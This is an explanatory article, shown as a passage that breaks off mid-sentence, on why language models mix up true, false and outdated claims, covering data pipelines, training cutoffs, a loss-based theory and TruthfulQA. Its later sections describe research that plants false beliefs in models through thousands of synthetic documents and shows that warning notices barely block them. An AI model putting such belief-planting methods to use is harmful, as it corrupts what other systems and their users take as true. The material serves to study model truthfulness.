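# Why language models confuse true, false and outdated information, and how they handle the date and credibility of sources

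## True, false and outdated statements, and what a model sees of their sources

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model learns most of what it can state about the world from an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. Those pages mix careful reporting with mistakes, jokes and statements that were true only for a while, and few are labelled to show which is which. Researchers have asked how well a model can still separate true claims from false and outdated ones, and how it handles the date and reliability of a source. Much of the answer depends on how text gets from the web into the model.

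Two invented examples illustrate these distinctions. In the first, a toolmaker called Harrow has had three chief executives: Adams until June 2023, Baker until June 2025, and Cole since then. In the second, a satirical website reported that Norway had moved its capital onto a ferry, and hundreds of other sites copied the story, many without saying where it came from.

### Kinds of statement

"Harrow makes tools" is true and will probably stay true. "Adams founded Harrow" was never true, because someone confused two people. "Adams runs Harrow" is an outdated fact, meaning a statement that was true when written but no longer is. It was true in 2022 and is false today. The ferry story was never true either, but its writer meant it as a joke and did not present it as true. The joke and the honest mistake are both plain declarative sentences, and the clues that distinguish them are in the surrounding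 context, such as the name of the site or the tone of the rest of the article.

A reader sorts such statements largely by their provenance, meaning who wrote them, where and when. Provenance gives the reader a date and helps the reader judge the source's credibility, which is how likely its statements are to be true, given its record. A source can be credible but outdated, or recent but unreliable. Harrow's annual report for 2022 is a highly credible source on who runs the company, but it is out of date and names the wrong person. A forum post from last week may be current but unreliable.

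A language model can repeat a claim from fiction as if it were fact. An early test, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), used 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, and counted an answer as true only if it was literally true of the real world. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered that they follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is likely given the text the model learned from. At its best, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person with internet access. GPT-3 is now obsolete, and the 58% figure is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary questions because the team had dropped many that it reliably got right.

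### From web page to model

Developers rarely publish how they prepare their training text. One exception is Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025 with its data and code. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Software extracted the words from the HTML, the code that lays out a page. Filters then removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which together made up 84.6% of the documents. Removing duplicates reduced the total to 9.7 billion.

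These filters don't check whether statements are true, and neither does the quality score that the team gave each surviving page. The score came from a classifier trained to favour text resembling chatbot exchanges and answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A well-written account of the Norwegian ferry would probably score well. The best-scoring pages could enter the training mix up to seven times. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supplied only 0.04% of the final mix, though the mix may also include copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites.

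Next, a program splits the text into tokens, which are typically words or parts of words (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). In pretraining, the longest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers it consists of, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. If some documents continue "the chief executive of Harrow is" with "Adams" and others with "Baker", they push the weights in different directions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the statements in this material have no "true/false" labels.

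A pretrained model continues text, and turning it into an assistant takes more training. Ettinger and colleagues first ran a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, including about 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer material generated from Reddit posts. They then finetuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, first with example answers and then with pairs of better and worse ones. Finally, they had the model practise tasks and rewarded good results. These stages change how a model answers and may teach it to say that it is unsure, but they start from weights that already encode what the model learned about Adams, Baker and the ferry in pretraining.

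### What gets lost on the way

Most of the information about a web page's origin appears outside the article, in the address bar, the masthead, the date or a menu entry such as "Satire". Cleaning software deliberately removes much of this, because menus and footers are repetitive and make poor training text. Penedo and colleagues found that small models did better on standard tests when they were trained on text from which an extraction tool had removed more of the menus and footers.

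Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Dripper*, built a small model that labels each block of a web page as main content or as something else. Their software first deletes the blocks that the page's code marks as headers or sidebars. For the test set, human annotators followed an explicit rule that what people write, including user comments, is main content, but usernames and timestamps are not. A forum post would therefore be kept without its author's username or the time it was posted.

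A newer system shows that the loss is uneven. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Dripper's output to help train one small model to do both the extraction and the cleaning. In an example from a property blog, their model cut the line that began with the posting date, "11/18/15", but kept the headline, which mentions October 2015. Their instructions for the cleaning step are to keep bylines and delete standard copyright footers, including the year. The model also paraphrases some badly written pages in full. A processed page may therefore have its author but no date, or have a date only because the writer mentioned one. Turns of phrase and mentions of current events offer further clues. How the leading companies treat dates and mastheads is mostly unknown because they keep their methods secret.

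Corpora built from Common Crawl usually store each page's web address, a form of metadata (information about a document, as distinct from its text). Standard training text leaves the address out, as Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Without it, they write, models "process all content as equivalent samples". Their example is Tim Cook of Apple, who appears in biographies as the company's chief executive and in a meme as a man who "doesn't cook anymore". Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe the resulting models as often "oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know.

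Corrections get lost in a different way, when they are published separately from the claim. If the satirical site adds a correction under its story, the correction may well survive with the article. If a newspaper debunks the story a year later, the debunking is another document among billions. Training mixes documents from all years, and nothing in the procedure links the correction to the claim it corrects.

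Copying adds a further distortion, because a model trains on every copy and widely shared stories, such as good jokes, have many. Removing duplicates only partly helps. The Olmo 3 team deleted exact copies, then near-copies, then any repeated passage of 500 bytes or more (roughly eighty English words), keeping at least one instance of each. These steps miss a one-sentence joke quoted on otherwise different pages, or a story retold in new words. Penedo and colleagues removed less. They looked for near-copies only within each of 96 snapshots of the web, because small models trained on text cleaned across all the snapshots had scored worse. A ferry story that stayed online for years could therefore enter their dataset dozens of times.

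The same step determines which chief executive's name stays in the training data. Suppose Harrow's "About us" page changed by a single name in 2023. The old and new versions are near-copies, and the Olmo 3 procedure keeps whichever the crawler fetched last. That is sensible, but a page can be fetched long after it was written, so an abandoned copy of the 2022 page on another site could be kept instead. Penedo and colleagues kept one page at random from each group of near-copies, so two versions in the same snapshot would have been equally likely to be kept.

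### The training cutoff and two kinds of outdated fact

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. For a model with a cutoff at the end of 2024, text about Harrow's chief executives Adams and Baker was available, but text about Cole as chief executive did not exist yet.

Suppose someone asks this model in December 2026 who runs Harrow. If the model answers "Adams", it has repeated a fact that was already outdated at the cutoff, even though its training text included the newer fact. Better learning from the same text could fix this error. If it answers "Baker", the fact changed after the cutoff and the model has given the best answer its text allowed, so only newer text can fix the error.

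In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for real office-holders, using dated records from the public database Wikidata. Their examples come from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023 for which they set the cutoff at September 2022. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, the model answered Toshiba, although Sharp had taken over by then, well within the model's training period. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Tom Wolf, who was governor at the cutoff but left office afterwards. They separate both errors from fabrication, where the name matches nobody on record. For example, when asked for the coach of a Croatian football club, the model gave a name that isn't in the club's list. Elbadry and colleagues concede that the list may have gaps, so some answers classed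 as fabrications may be real names.

A model's training data often has no single cutoff date, which blurs the line between the two kinds of outdated fact. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of December 2024, but its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023 and its scientific papers with LaTeX notation from April 2023. Its copy of Wikipedia would list Adams as in charge of Harrow, while its newest web pages would list Baker.

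Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the size of such mismatches. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's wording a model predicted best. That month is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, which can differ from the cutoff its developers report. The two cutoffs agreed for GPT-J, Pythia and GPT-Neo, which all matched March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that appeared three times in their training data. The RedPajama model was trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 but matched 2019 best. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that old text caused the mismatch. New web crawls contain many outdated pages, and deduplication misses outdated near-copies of articles. One Falcon model was trained on a dataset that excluded wikipedia.org, but it still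 matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

Those are open models from 2021 to early 2024, small by present standards. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5 from 2025. Its question set, *TempoMed-Bench*, covers clinical guidelines by year. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. A plausible reason is that people keep writing about a change for years, so the training data contains little about changes made shortly before the cutoff.

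Asking a model for its cutoff does not reliably establish the date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for estimating cutoffs from outside, warns that a model may state a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from long after its training ended.

### What a model has learned and what it has in front of it

Everything so far concerns parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. A model can also use its context, which is the text it is given when answering, such as the user's question, a pasted article or pages fetched by a search tool. Sources play a different role in parametric knowledge than they do in context.

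When a user pastes the ferry story into a chatbot with its masthead intact, the word "Satire" is among the tokens that shape the answer. The model may also have learned from other people's remarks that the site publishes jokes. Pretraining doesn't require the model to weigh such evidence, and has no step at which the model accepts or rejects a claim. It adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely, whether the text comes from the satirical site or the statistics office. A masthead left in the training text could make a difference, since the model would then learn to predict the story as what follows that masthead. Only experiments can settle whether the effect would carry over to a plain question about Norway's capital.

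A model can therefore judge a source fairly well when reading it in context but poorly when learning from it in training. Gao and colleagues happened to test part of this on a model of 1.6 billion weights that was trained in the standard way, with no web addresses added to its documents. When they put "en.wikipedia.org" at the start of its context, it produced less toxic text, so it had evidently learned something about the address. But adding an address chosen to suit each test raised its average score only from 55.7 to 55.8. The model was small and had not been finetuned, and current assistants can reason far better about a page's origin when they can see it.

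Text in a model's context can also mislead it. In 2024 Google's search answers recommended putting glue on pizza after drawing on a fetched page that contained an old Reddit joke. A page from 2022 that names Adams can mislead a model in the same way, most easily if the software that fetched the page has removed its date.

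## Theory: what next-word prediction rewards

The way pretraining scores predictions explains why a model can answer "Adams" even though its training text also named Cole. Each token carries a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss, measured in nats, is 0 when p is 1, 0.693 when p is 0.5 and 2.303 when p is 0.1. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all the text.

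### The best guess from undated text

A model's training text might run into 2026 and include 1,000 sentences that begin "the chief executive of Harrow is". Adams had the job longest, so 600 of them name Adams. Another 300 name Baker, and 100 name Cole, who has the job now. None of the sentences includes a date or any other clue to when it was written. The words before the name are always the same, so the model has to use one set of probabilities for the name in all 1,000 sentences.

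If those probabilities are a, b and c, the average loss is −(0.6 ln a + 0.3 ln b + 0.1 ln c). Moving a little probability from Cole to Adams lowers the loss in proportion to 0.6/a and raises it in proportion to 0.1/c. At the minimum, no such move between any two answers lowers the loss, so 0.6/a, 0.3/b and 0.1/c must be equal. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. The best prediction is therefore a mixture of all the answers, each weighted by how often people wrote it.

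| Prediction | Adams | Baker | Cole | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
| Equal odds | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.099 |
| Nearly sure of the oldest answer | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.854 |
| Nearly sure of the current answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 2.707 |

A model that gave the current answer nearly all the probability would have three times the loss of one that matched the proportions in the training text, and training would push it back towards "Adams". The model that matches the proportions still has a loss of 0.898 nats per sentence, which is the entropy of the mixture. Training can't reduce this loss further while the sentences look alike. A model that always gives its most likely answer will output "Adams" every time, whereas one that samples answers according to their probabilities will output "Cole" about one time in ten.

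Copying the proportions can also favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that when an error can take many forms, its probability is split between them. Suppose 400 sentences give someone's correct birth year and 600 give wrong ones, spread evenly over twenty other years. The correct year gets a probability of 0.4 and each wrong one only 0.03, so the likeliest answer is right although most of the sentences are wrong. Outdated facts and popular jokes don't scatter like this, because people repeat the same wrong answer, such as "Adams" for Harrow or "ferry" in the ferry story. Krestnikov's experiments with small models are consistent with this explanation, since the models mostly didn't favour right answers over wrong ones that followed one consistent rule.

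### What a date is worth

If every sentence also gives a date before the name, and that date determines who was in charge, a model that has learned the three terms of office can predict each name with certainty. The dates reduce its loss from 0.898 nats per sentence to zero.

Dates are rarely that common. If only 50 of the 1,000 sentences have one, and those 50 name Adams, Baker and Cole in the same proportions as the rest, using the dates lowers the average loss over all the sentences by 0.05 × 0.898, or 0.045 nats. The reduction is still 0.898 nats on each dated sentence, so a large model with enough text can benefit from learning what the dates mean. But the average reduction is small, and learning many other patterns in the text would lower the loss more.

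Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, derive the general rule. They write I for the identity of a fact (here, "Harrow's chief executive"), V for its value (the name) and Y for the year. Without the year, the best predictor is the mixture of values across years, and its loss is the entropy H(V | I), the uncertainty about the value once the fact is known. With the year, the best possible loss is H(V | I, Y). The value of knowing the year is the difference:

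MI(V; Y | I) = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between value and year. It is zero for a fact that never changes, such as a birthplace, and for Harrow it is 0.898 − 0 = 0.898 nats. The year may not always determine the name, however. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sentences dated from 2023, with half naming Adams and half Baker, and every other year had only one name. Those 100 sentences would each keep a loss of 0.693 nats even with the year known, which averages to 0.069 over all 1,000. Knowing the year would then reduce the average loss by 0.898 − 0.069 = 0.829 nats.

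The formula gives the most that a perfect predictor could save, and a real model may save less. The saving also depends on which sentences appear close together. In Zhao and Zhu's invented biographies, knowing the year could save 0.69 bits (0.48 nats) per record in shuffled text but at most 0.01 bits when each person's records came in date order, because neighbouring records then nearly always agreed. Stating the year also adds little if the page has already mentioned a product launched in 2026. A date at the foot of the page can't help the model predict a name above it, because the model has to predict the name before it reaches the date.

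Learning what dates mean also doesn't fix the model's answer to an undated question. If the model has mastered the 50 dated sentences, it will complete "In 2026, the chief executive of Harrow is" with "Cole". But a prompt without the year resembles the other 950 sentences, for which the best probabilities are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss doesn't reward the model for reading a missing date as "now".

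### What a source label is worth

The same formula applies if we replace the year with the source. Suppose that of 1,000 sentences about Norway's capital, 900 name Oslo and 100, all from the satirical site or its copiers, name a ferry. Without source labels, the best prediction assigns a probability of 0.9 to Oslo and 0.1 to the ferry, for an average loss of 0.325 nats. If every ferry sentence followed the word "Satire", and no other sentence did, a model could eliminate this loss by learning the connection.

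The model would learn that "ferry" tends to follow the label "Satire". The label "Site 17" would be just as useful if it appeared in the same places. A label is useful when it helps predict what a source writes, so credibility matters only where reliable and unreliable sources write different things. If a careful newspaper and a careless site print the same sentence, knowing which of them printed it doesn't improve the prediction of that sentence, even if only one of them checked the claim.

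### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

The imitative falsehoods that Lin and colleagues described in 2021 follow from this reasoning. Many people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so better prediction could make a model more likely to give that answer. Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models to produce more imitative falsehoods, a pattern they called inverse scaling. They contrasted these falsehoods with errors like GPT-3's answer of 14,812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Better prediction should remove such errors, because hardly anyone writes them.

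The models of the time behaved that way. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful on *TruthfulQA* than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked about the mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless remark about glass, and the largest repeated the superstition. Vague answers helped the small models, because the test counted even "No comment" as truthful. But larger models also did worse when they chose among supplied answers instead of writing their own. The larger models did better on control questions, which Lin and colleagues made by changing one to three words in the original questions so that they were about ordinary trivia instead of misconceptions. This suggests that imitation caused the errors, but the evidence is indirect because it doesn't include how often each falsehood appeared in the training text.

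Inverse scaling has since mostly disappeared. In January 2025 Lin and colleagues released a version of TruthfulQA with two answers per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The strongest model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, probably came close to human performance. They also reported that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, which have had only pretraining. But base models scored well below chat models of the same general ability, so some of the progress comes from later training.

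Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families and found that in most families, *TruthfulQA* scores fell as small models grew, then rose again beyond a certain size. That size was about 3.5 billion weights for the Pythia models, with wide uncertainty, and ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion in other families. The Phi and Qwen3 families, whose developers selected their training text more carefully, showed no fall. This is one researcher's analysis of published scores, and those families differ in more than their data. Still, the pattern fits the theory, since changing the training text changes which answers are common in it. Very small models still tend to choose the false answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 22.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where guessing would give about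 26%.

A high score on *TruthfulQA* has become harder to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option on the original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The two-answer version, made in response, has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time, also without the question. Because the questions concern misconceptions, the true answer is often some form of "no". When Namjoo and colleagues removed the answer pairs that most reinforced these cues, their classifier did little better than chance on the remaining 476.

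*TruthfulQA*'s questions have also been public since 2021, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that they have leaked into training data. The benchmark still illustrates well how imitation can go wrong, but it is no longer a very informative test of the best current models.

### Inferring who is writing, and when

The mixture argument depends on the sentences looking alike, but real text contains many clues, and a model that uses them predicts better. Suppose that half of the 100 sentences naming Cole follow a mention of Harrow's new factory, and that only 5 of the other 900 do. After such a mention, the best probability for Cole is 50 out of 55, or 0.91, even without a date in the text. Pretraining rewards a model for learning this connection just as it rewards using a printed date.

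Clues to the writer work the same way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make that speaker's text easier to predict. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes an ideal case in which, with representative data and complete training, a base model's predictions in any context would match the range of things people write in that context. The model would then continue the opening of a conspiracy blog or a textbook with the kind of text that usually follows in such a source. Next-word prediction therefore favours distinguishing between sources, provided that the clues survive in the text and that different sources write differently.

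Writing style can also indicate when a text was written. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes finetuning GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on about two thousand passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. An automatic dating model then assigned its writing to nearly the same years as real prose from that period. The paper calls this "not a very sensitive test", because the dating model had never learned to spot anachronisms. Imitating the style of a period is also much easier than keeping track of what was true then.

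A plain question such as "What happens if you break a mirror?" gives few clues about who should answer it. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that writers who tend to be right share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They propose that a model can group these writers into a "truthful persona", infer from the context whether that persona is speaking, and answer the question accordingly. The model would then have something like a general sense of truthfulness, even though nobody had labelled any statement as true.

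Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers released in 2023. They recorded Alpaca's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token, as it read questions from *TruthfulQA*. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe scored about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Something in the question evidently affected whether the answer would be true, and they think it was the question's style or a false assumption built into it.

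Joshi and colleagues next finetuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. Truthfulness rose from 39% to 74% when scored by an automatic grader, and from 32% to 58% when the researchers graded the answers themselves. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. Training on about 160 questions worked as well as training on the full set, while the same amount of ordinary quiz material brought no gain. The researchers argue that so few unrelated examples can't have taught Alpaca the missing facts, so the training must have changed which persona it adopted.

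Alpaca may instead have learned that "no" is usually the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues partly concede in a footnote. Later work by Namjoo and colleagues strengthens that concern. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of several small models, using *TruthfulQA* answers, and tested them on new questions whose false answers had the hedged, negative style of *TruthfulQA*'s true ones. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, a 2024 model, chose the true answer only 27% of the time. Joshi and colleagues also tested Alpaca on 83 misconceptions from another collection. Truthful training raised its score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training lowered it to 31%.

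Their cleanest evidence comes from a tiny model they trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of an invented author, and each operation had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, two authors were nearly always right about all four operations and a third was nearly always wrong. The training data also included four newcomers, each using only three of the operations. For the fourth operation, the model predicted true answers for the newcomer with the best record and false answers for the one with the worst. In another version, each of the three original authors was right about only two operations, with little overlap. The training data then had no group of generally reliable authors, and the model predicted false answers even for the best newcomer.

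Joshi and colleagues also found that the model's hidden states contained both the true and the false answer, whichever author was named. The model seemed to compute both answers and select one based on the author. If large models do the same, finetuning would only need to change which answer they select. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) offers loosely related evidence from Qwen2.5 base models, in which the number of examples needed to correct truthfulness errors fell roughly in proportion to model size. But much of that advantage disappeared when the target depended on each model's starting error rate, so the larger models may just have had fewer errors to correct.

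Reliable authors were also easier to identify in the arithmetic experiment than on the web, because every equation named its author and the reliable authors agreed on nearly everything. Only the experimenters knew which meanings were "true". The model learned which authors agreed with one another, and it would have learned a group of consistently mistaken authors equally well. A model trained on the web could learn the shared habits of accurate writers and still treat an imitator's false claims as accurate.

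The wider idea that models simulate kinds of author has gained support since 2023. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that hidden-state patterns corresponding to character traits were present after only 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and that later training changed how the traits showed without erasing the patterns. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), finetuning on third-person stories about people gave the assistant some of the characters' traits. But these studies are mainly about character, and a model could adopt an honest character and still have the wrong facts.

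That gap matters most for outdated facts. A truthful persona might help a model reject the ferry claim, because satirists and statisticians write differently, but it helps much less with Harrow. The careful journalist who named Adams in 2022 and the one who named Cole in 2026 may share a style, an employer and a record of accuracy, and may even be the same person. To tell their sentences apart, a model needs a clue to when each was written.

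## Training experiments with planted claims, source tags and warnings

Most outsiders don't know what text a commercial model was trained on, so they can seldom tell from its answers which clues in that text it learned from. Researchers therefore write the training text themselves. They plant a claim, attach a label or warning to it, and test how the model answers after training. Most of these experiments finetune an existing model, but one group of experiments trains small models from scratch.

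### Learning which source to believe

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from a source's new statements if that source's earlier statements were reliable. They mainly used Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023 that is small and old by present standards. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random alias, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". They then gave the model short definitions, each consisting of a tag, an alias and a name, to tell it who was who. The tags were random six-character strings that had no prior meaning to the model. One tag marked the reliable source and another the unreliable one.

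In the first stage of finetuning, the model read definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers. For example, if one defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched. If one defined abc as Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else, such as a person who lived in Britain. Learning the definitions with the reliable tag therefore helped the model predict the answers, while learning the others didn't.

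The second stage contained only definitions, all of new aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the model about these new people and counted an answer as right if it fitted the definition. The model did better on people whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for favouring that tag. The first stage had changed how much the model later learned from each source, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

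They describe the difference, measured over 20 runs with fresh aliases and tags, as "small but significant". It was larger when they asked for the person outright ("What is the name of xyz?"), although the model got fewer of those questions right overall. On the same question, the model named people correctly more often when their second-stage definitions carried a tag it had never seen than when the reliable tag had introduced them. If the model had simply learned to trust the reliable tag, the opposite should have happened. The researchers have no explanation, though the reliable tag did do better when they merged the two stages into one run. On this question, the evidence that a bad record counts against a source is firmer than the evidence that a good record counts in its favour.

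The team also made the tags less dependable. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two tags alike. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than right definitions with the unreliable one, even though its training data included answers that showed which definitions were wrong. A model that learned from the web in this way would tend to favor Harrow's 2022 annual report over a forum post that correctly named Cole.

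When the tag came last, after the alias and the name, the effect disappeared on the direct questions and weakened on the others. A date or "Satire" label at the foot of an article also comes after the text it describes. Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model must have learned that Cleopatra was a queen before it can distinguish a good definition from a bad one. They found the effect again in the larger GPT-Neo models from 2021 and in Llama-2-7B from 2023, but they did not test newer and much larger models.

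It is not yet known why ordinary training produces this effect. One possible explanation involves how each document changes the model's weights. During the first stage, the weight change from a definition with the reliable tag became more closely aligned with the change that would improve answers about that person, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. The two changes were less aligned for definitions with the unreliable tag.

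The model seems to use the tag without storing it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes on the model's hidden states as it answered questions. With the usual word order, the probes could not detect which tag had introduced a person. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is missing, and the probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag. But the result suggests that a model can learn more from a better source and still be unable to identify that source later.

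In a related experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), two sources gave conflicting descriptions of the same invented chatbots, and examples of the chatbots' behaviour agreed with one source more often. In every condition, the finetuned models, all from 2023 or earlier, learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

Such trust can also lead a model to wrong answers. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes finetuning Qwen3, a 2025 model, on questions in which an annotation marked one of the options. The more often the annotation marked the right option in training, the more often the model later followed it when it marked a wrong one. The model could see the annotation when it answered, which makes the task easier than remembering a source. The paper suggests that the model followed the annotation because this may be easier to learn than solving the problem.

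As in the earlier arithmetic experiment with invented authors, "reliable" means only consistent with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore treat widespread conspiracy theories as reliable.

### Warnings that a model can read but learns past

A warning in plain English already has a meaning, so the model doesn't have to learn one during training, as it does with a random string. Krasheninnikov and colleagues briefly tested the simplest case, using "is" and "is not" as the tags and skipping the first stage. The model linked aliases to names better when the tag was "is", but the "not" made no difference on questions about attributes such as a person's country.

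Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, put much blunter warnings on much longer texts. For each false claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, in the style of news stories, textbooks and academic papers. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from late 2024, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Another was that Kansas voters had approved an abortion measure that they in fact rejected in 2022. The most blatant claims included a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. A second model graded whether the finetuned model's answers fitted the false claim or the truth, so "belief" here means only answering in line with a claim.

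In the disclaimer experiment, every planted document opened with a notice. The shortest version said the document was synthetic and had been inserted to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed which parts were untrue, and another called the text a fake from "Makebelievistan". The notices weakened the model's belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified the notice and classified the documents as false.

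The gap makes more sense given how the two tasks differ. To judge a document, the model has to produce a verdict, and a notice in its context makes "false" the likely one. Training on the document only improves the model's predictions of the text, and the notice is followed by the same confident sentences about 450°F as before. The notice can affect learning only by changing the model's predictions of those sentences.

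The earlier calculation about source labels suggests why the notice changed so little. Learning a label helps a model predict text when labelled text differs from unlabelled text. Here every planted document about cakes carried the notice, and the ordinary web pages would rarely have mentioned oven temperatures. The model could therefore lower its loss just as well by making 450°F more likely everywhere as by confining it to documents with a notice. This is an inference from the design. Slocum and colleagues leave two readings open: the model may not use its ability to spot falsehoods during training, or it may recognise the falsehood and absorb it anyway. It is less clear why blatant claims behaved differently, but they were harder to plant even without a notice.

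An instruction to pretend that a false claim was true did block the learning when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats instead of documents. Each chat opened with a false story, a statement that it was false and the instruction to pretend. After finetuning, the model didn't answer in line with the claim when this opening was absent. The researchers think that training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The opening also contained the whole story, so the model could predict much of the chat from context, and training may have had less to store in the weights. The same instruction at the top of a document weakened the model's belief in the claim but didn't reliably prevent it.

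The apparent credibility of a source made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents so that the claims came from famous people and institutions, from invented ones or from nobody in particular, and the model learned them about equally well. The only change that lowered belief was replacing technical language with everyday words, which had a modest effect on some of the tests. These results seem to conflict with Krasheninnikov's tag experiment, but the tags there predicted what other documents in the training set would contain, whereas a famous university's name on a planted paper did not.

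Finetuning on the documents changed the Llama model's answers even though the original model had rated many of them as obviously machine-written. After finetuning, the model rated the documents about its own planted claim as more realistic than before, and for some plausible claims it rated them as more realistic than a sample of real web pages. Without the notices, finetuning planted the claims at least as effectively in larger models as in smaller ones from the same family. It was especially effective in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 and the most capable model tested.

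### Errors that scatter and errors that agree

A model has already learned many facts before finetuning, such as the usual temperature for baking a cake. To avoid this, Krestnikov trained small transformers, the design behind most current language models, from scratch on mathematics. In the main experiments, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so the models could not use frequency to choose between them.

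The title *Truth as a Compression Artifact* comes from the idea behind the paper's first version, released in March 2026, that training might favour truth as a side effect of favouring whatever is compact. Predicting text well amounts to compressing it, and one set of correct rules takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. A false system with equally simple rules would have the same advantage. The revised version keeps this idea as motivation but withdraws the claim to have measured it, because the original scoring was flawed.

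The usual score compares a correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the model gives the correct one more probability. But wrong solutions, like the wrong birth years in the earlier example, split their probability between many forms. With twelve forms, about the average here, a model with no preference gives the correct solution 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.04. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model expects an error half the time. Krestnikov's replacement adds up all the wrong forms:

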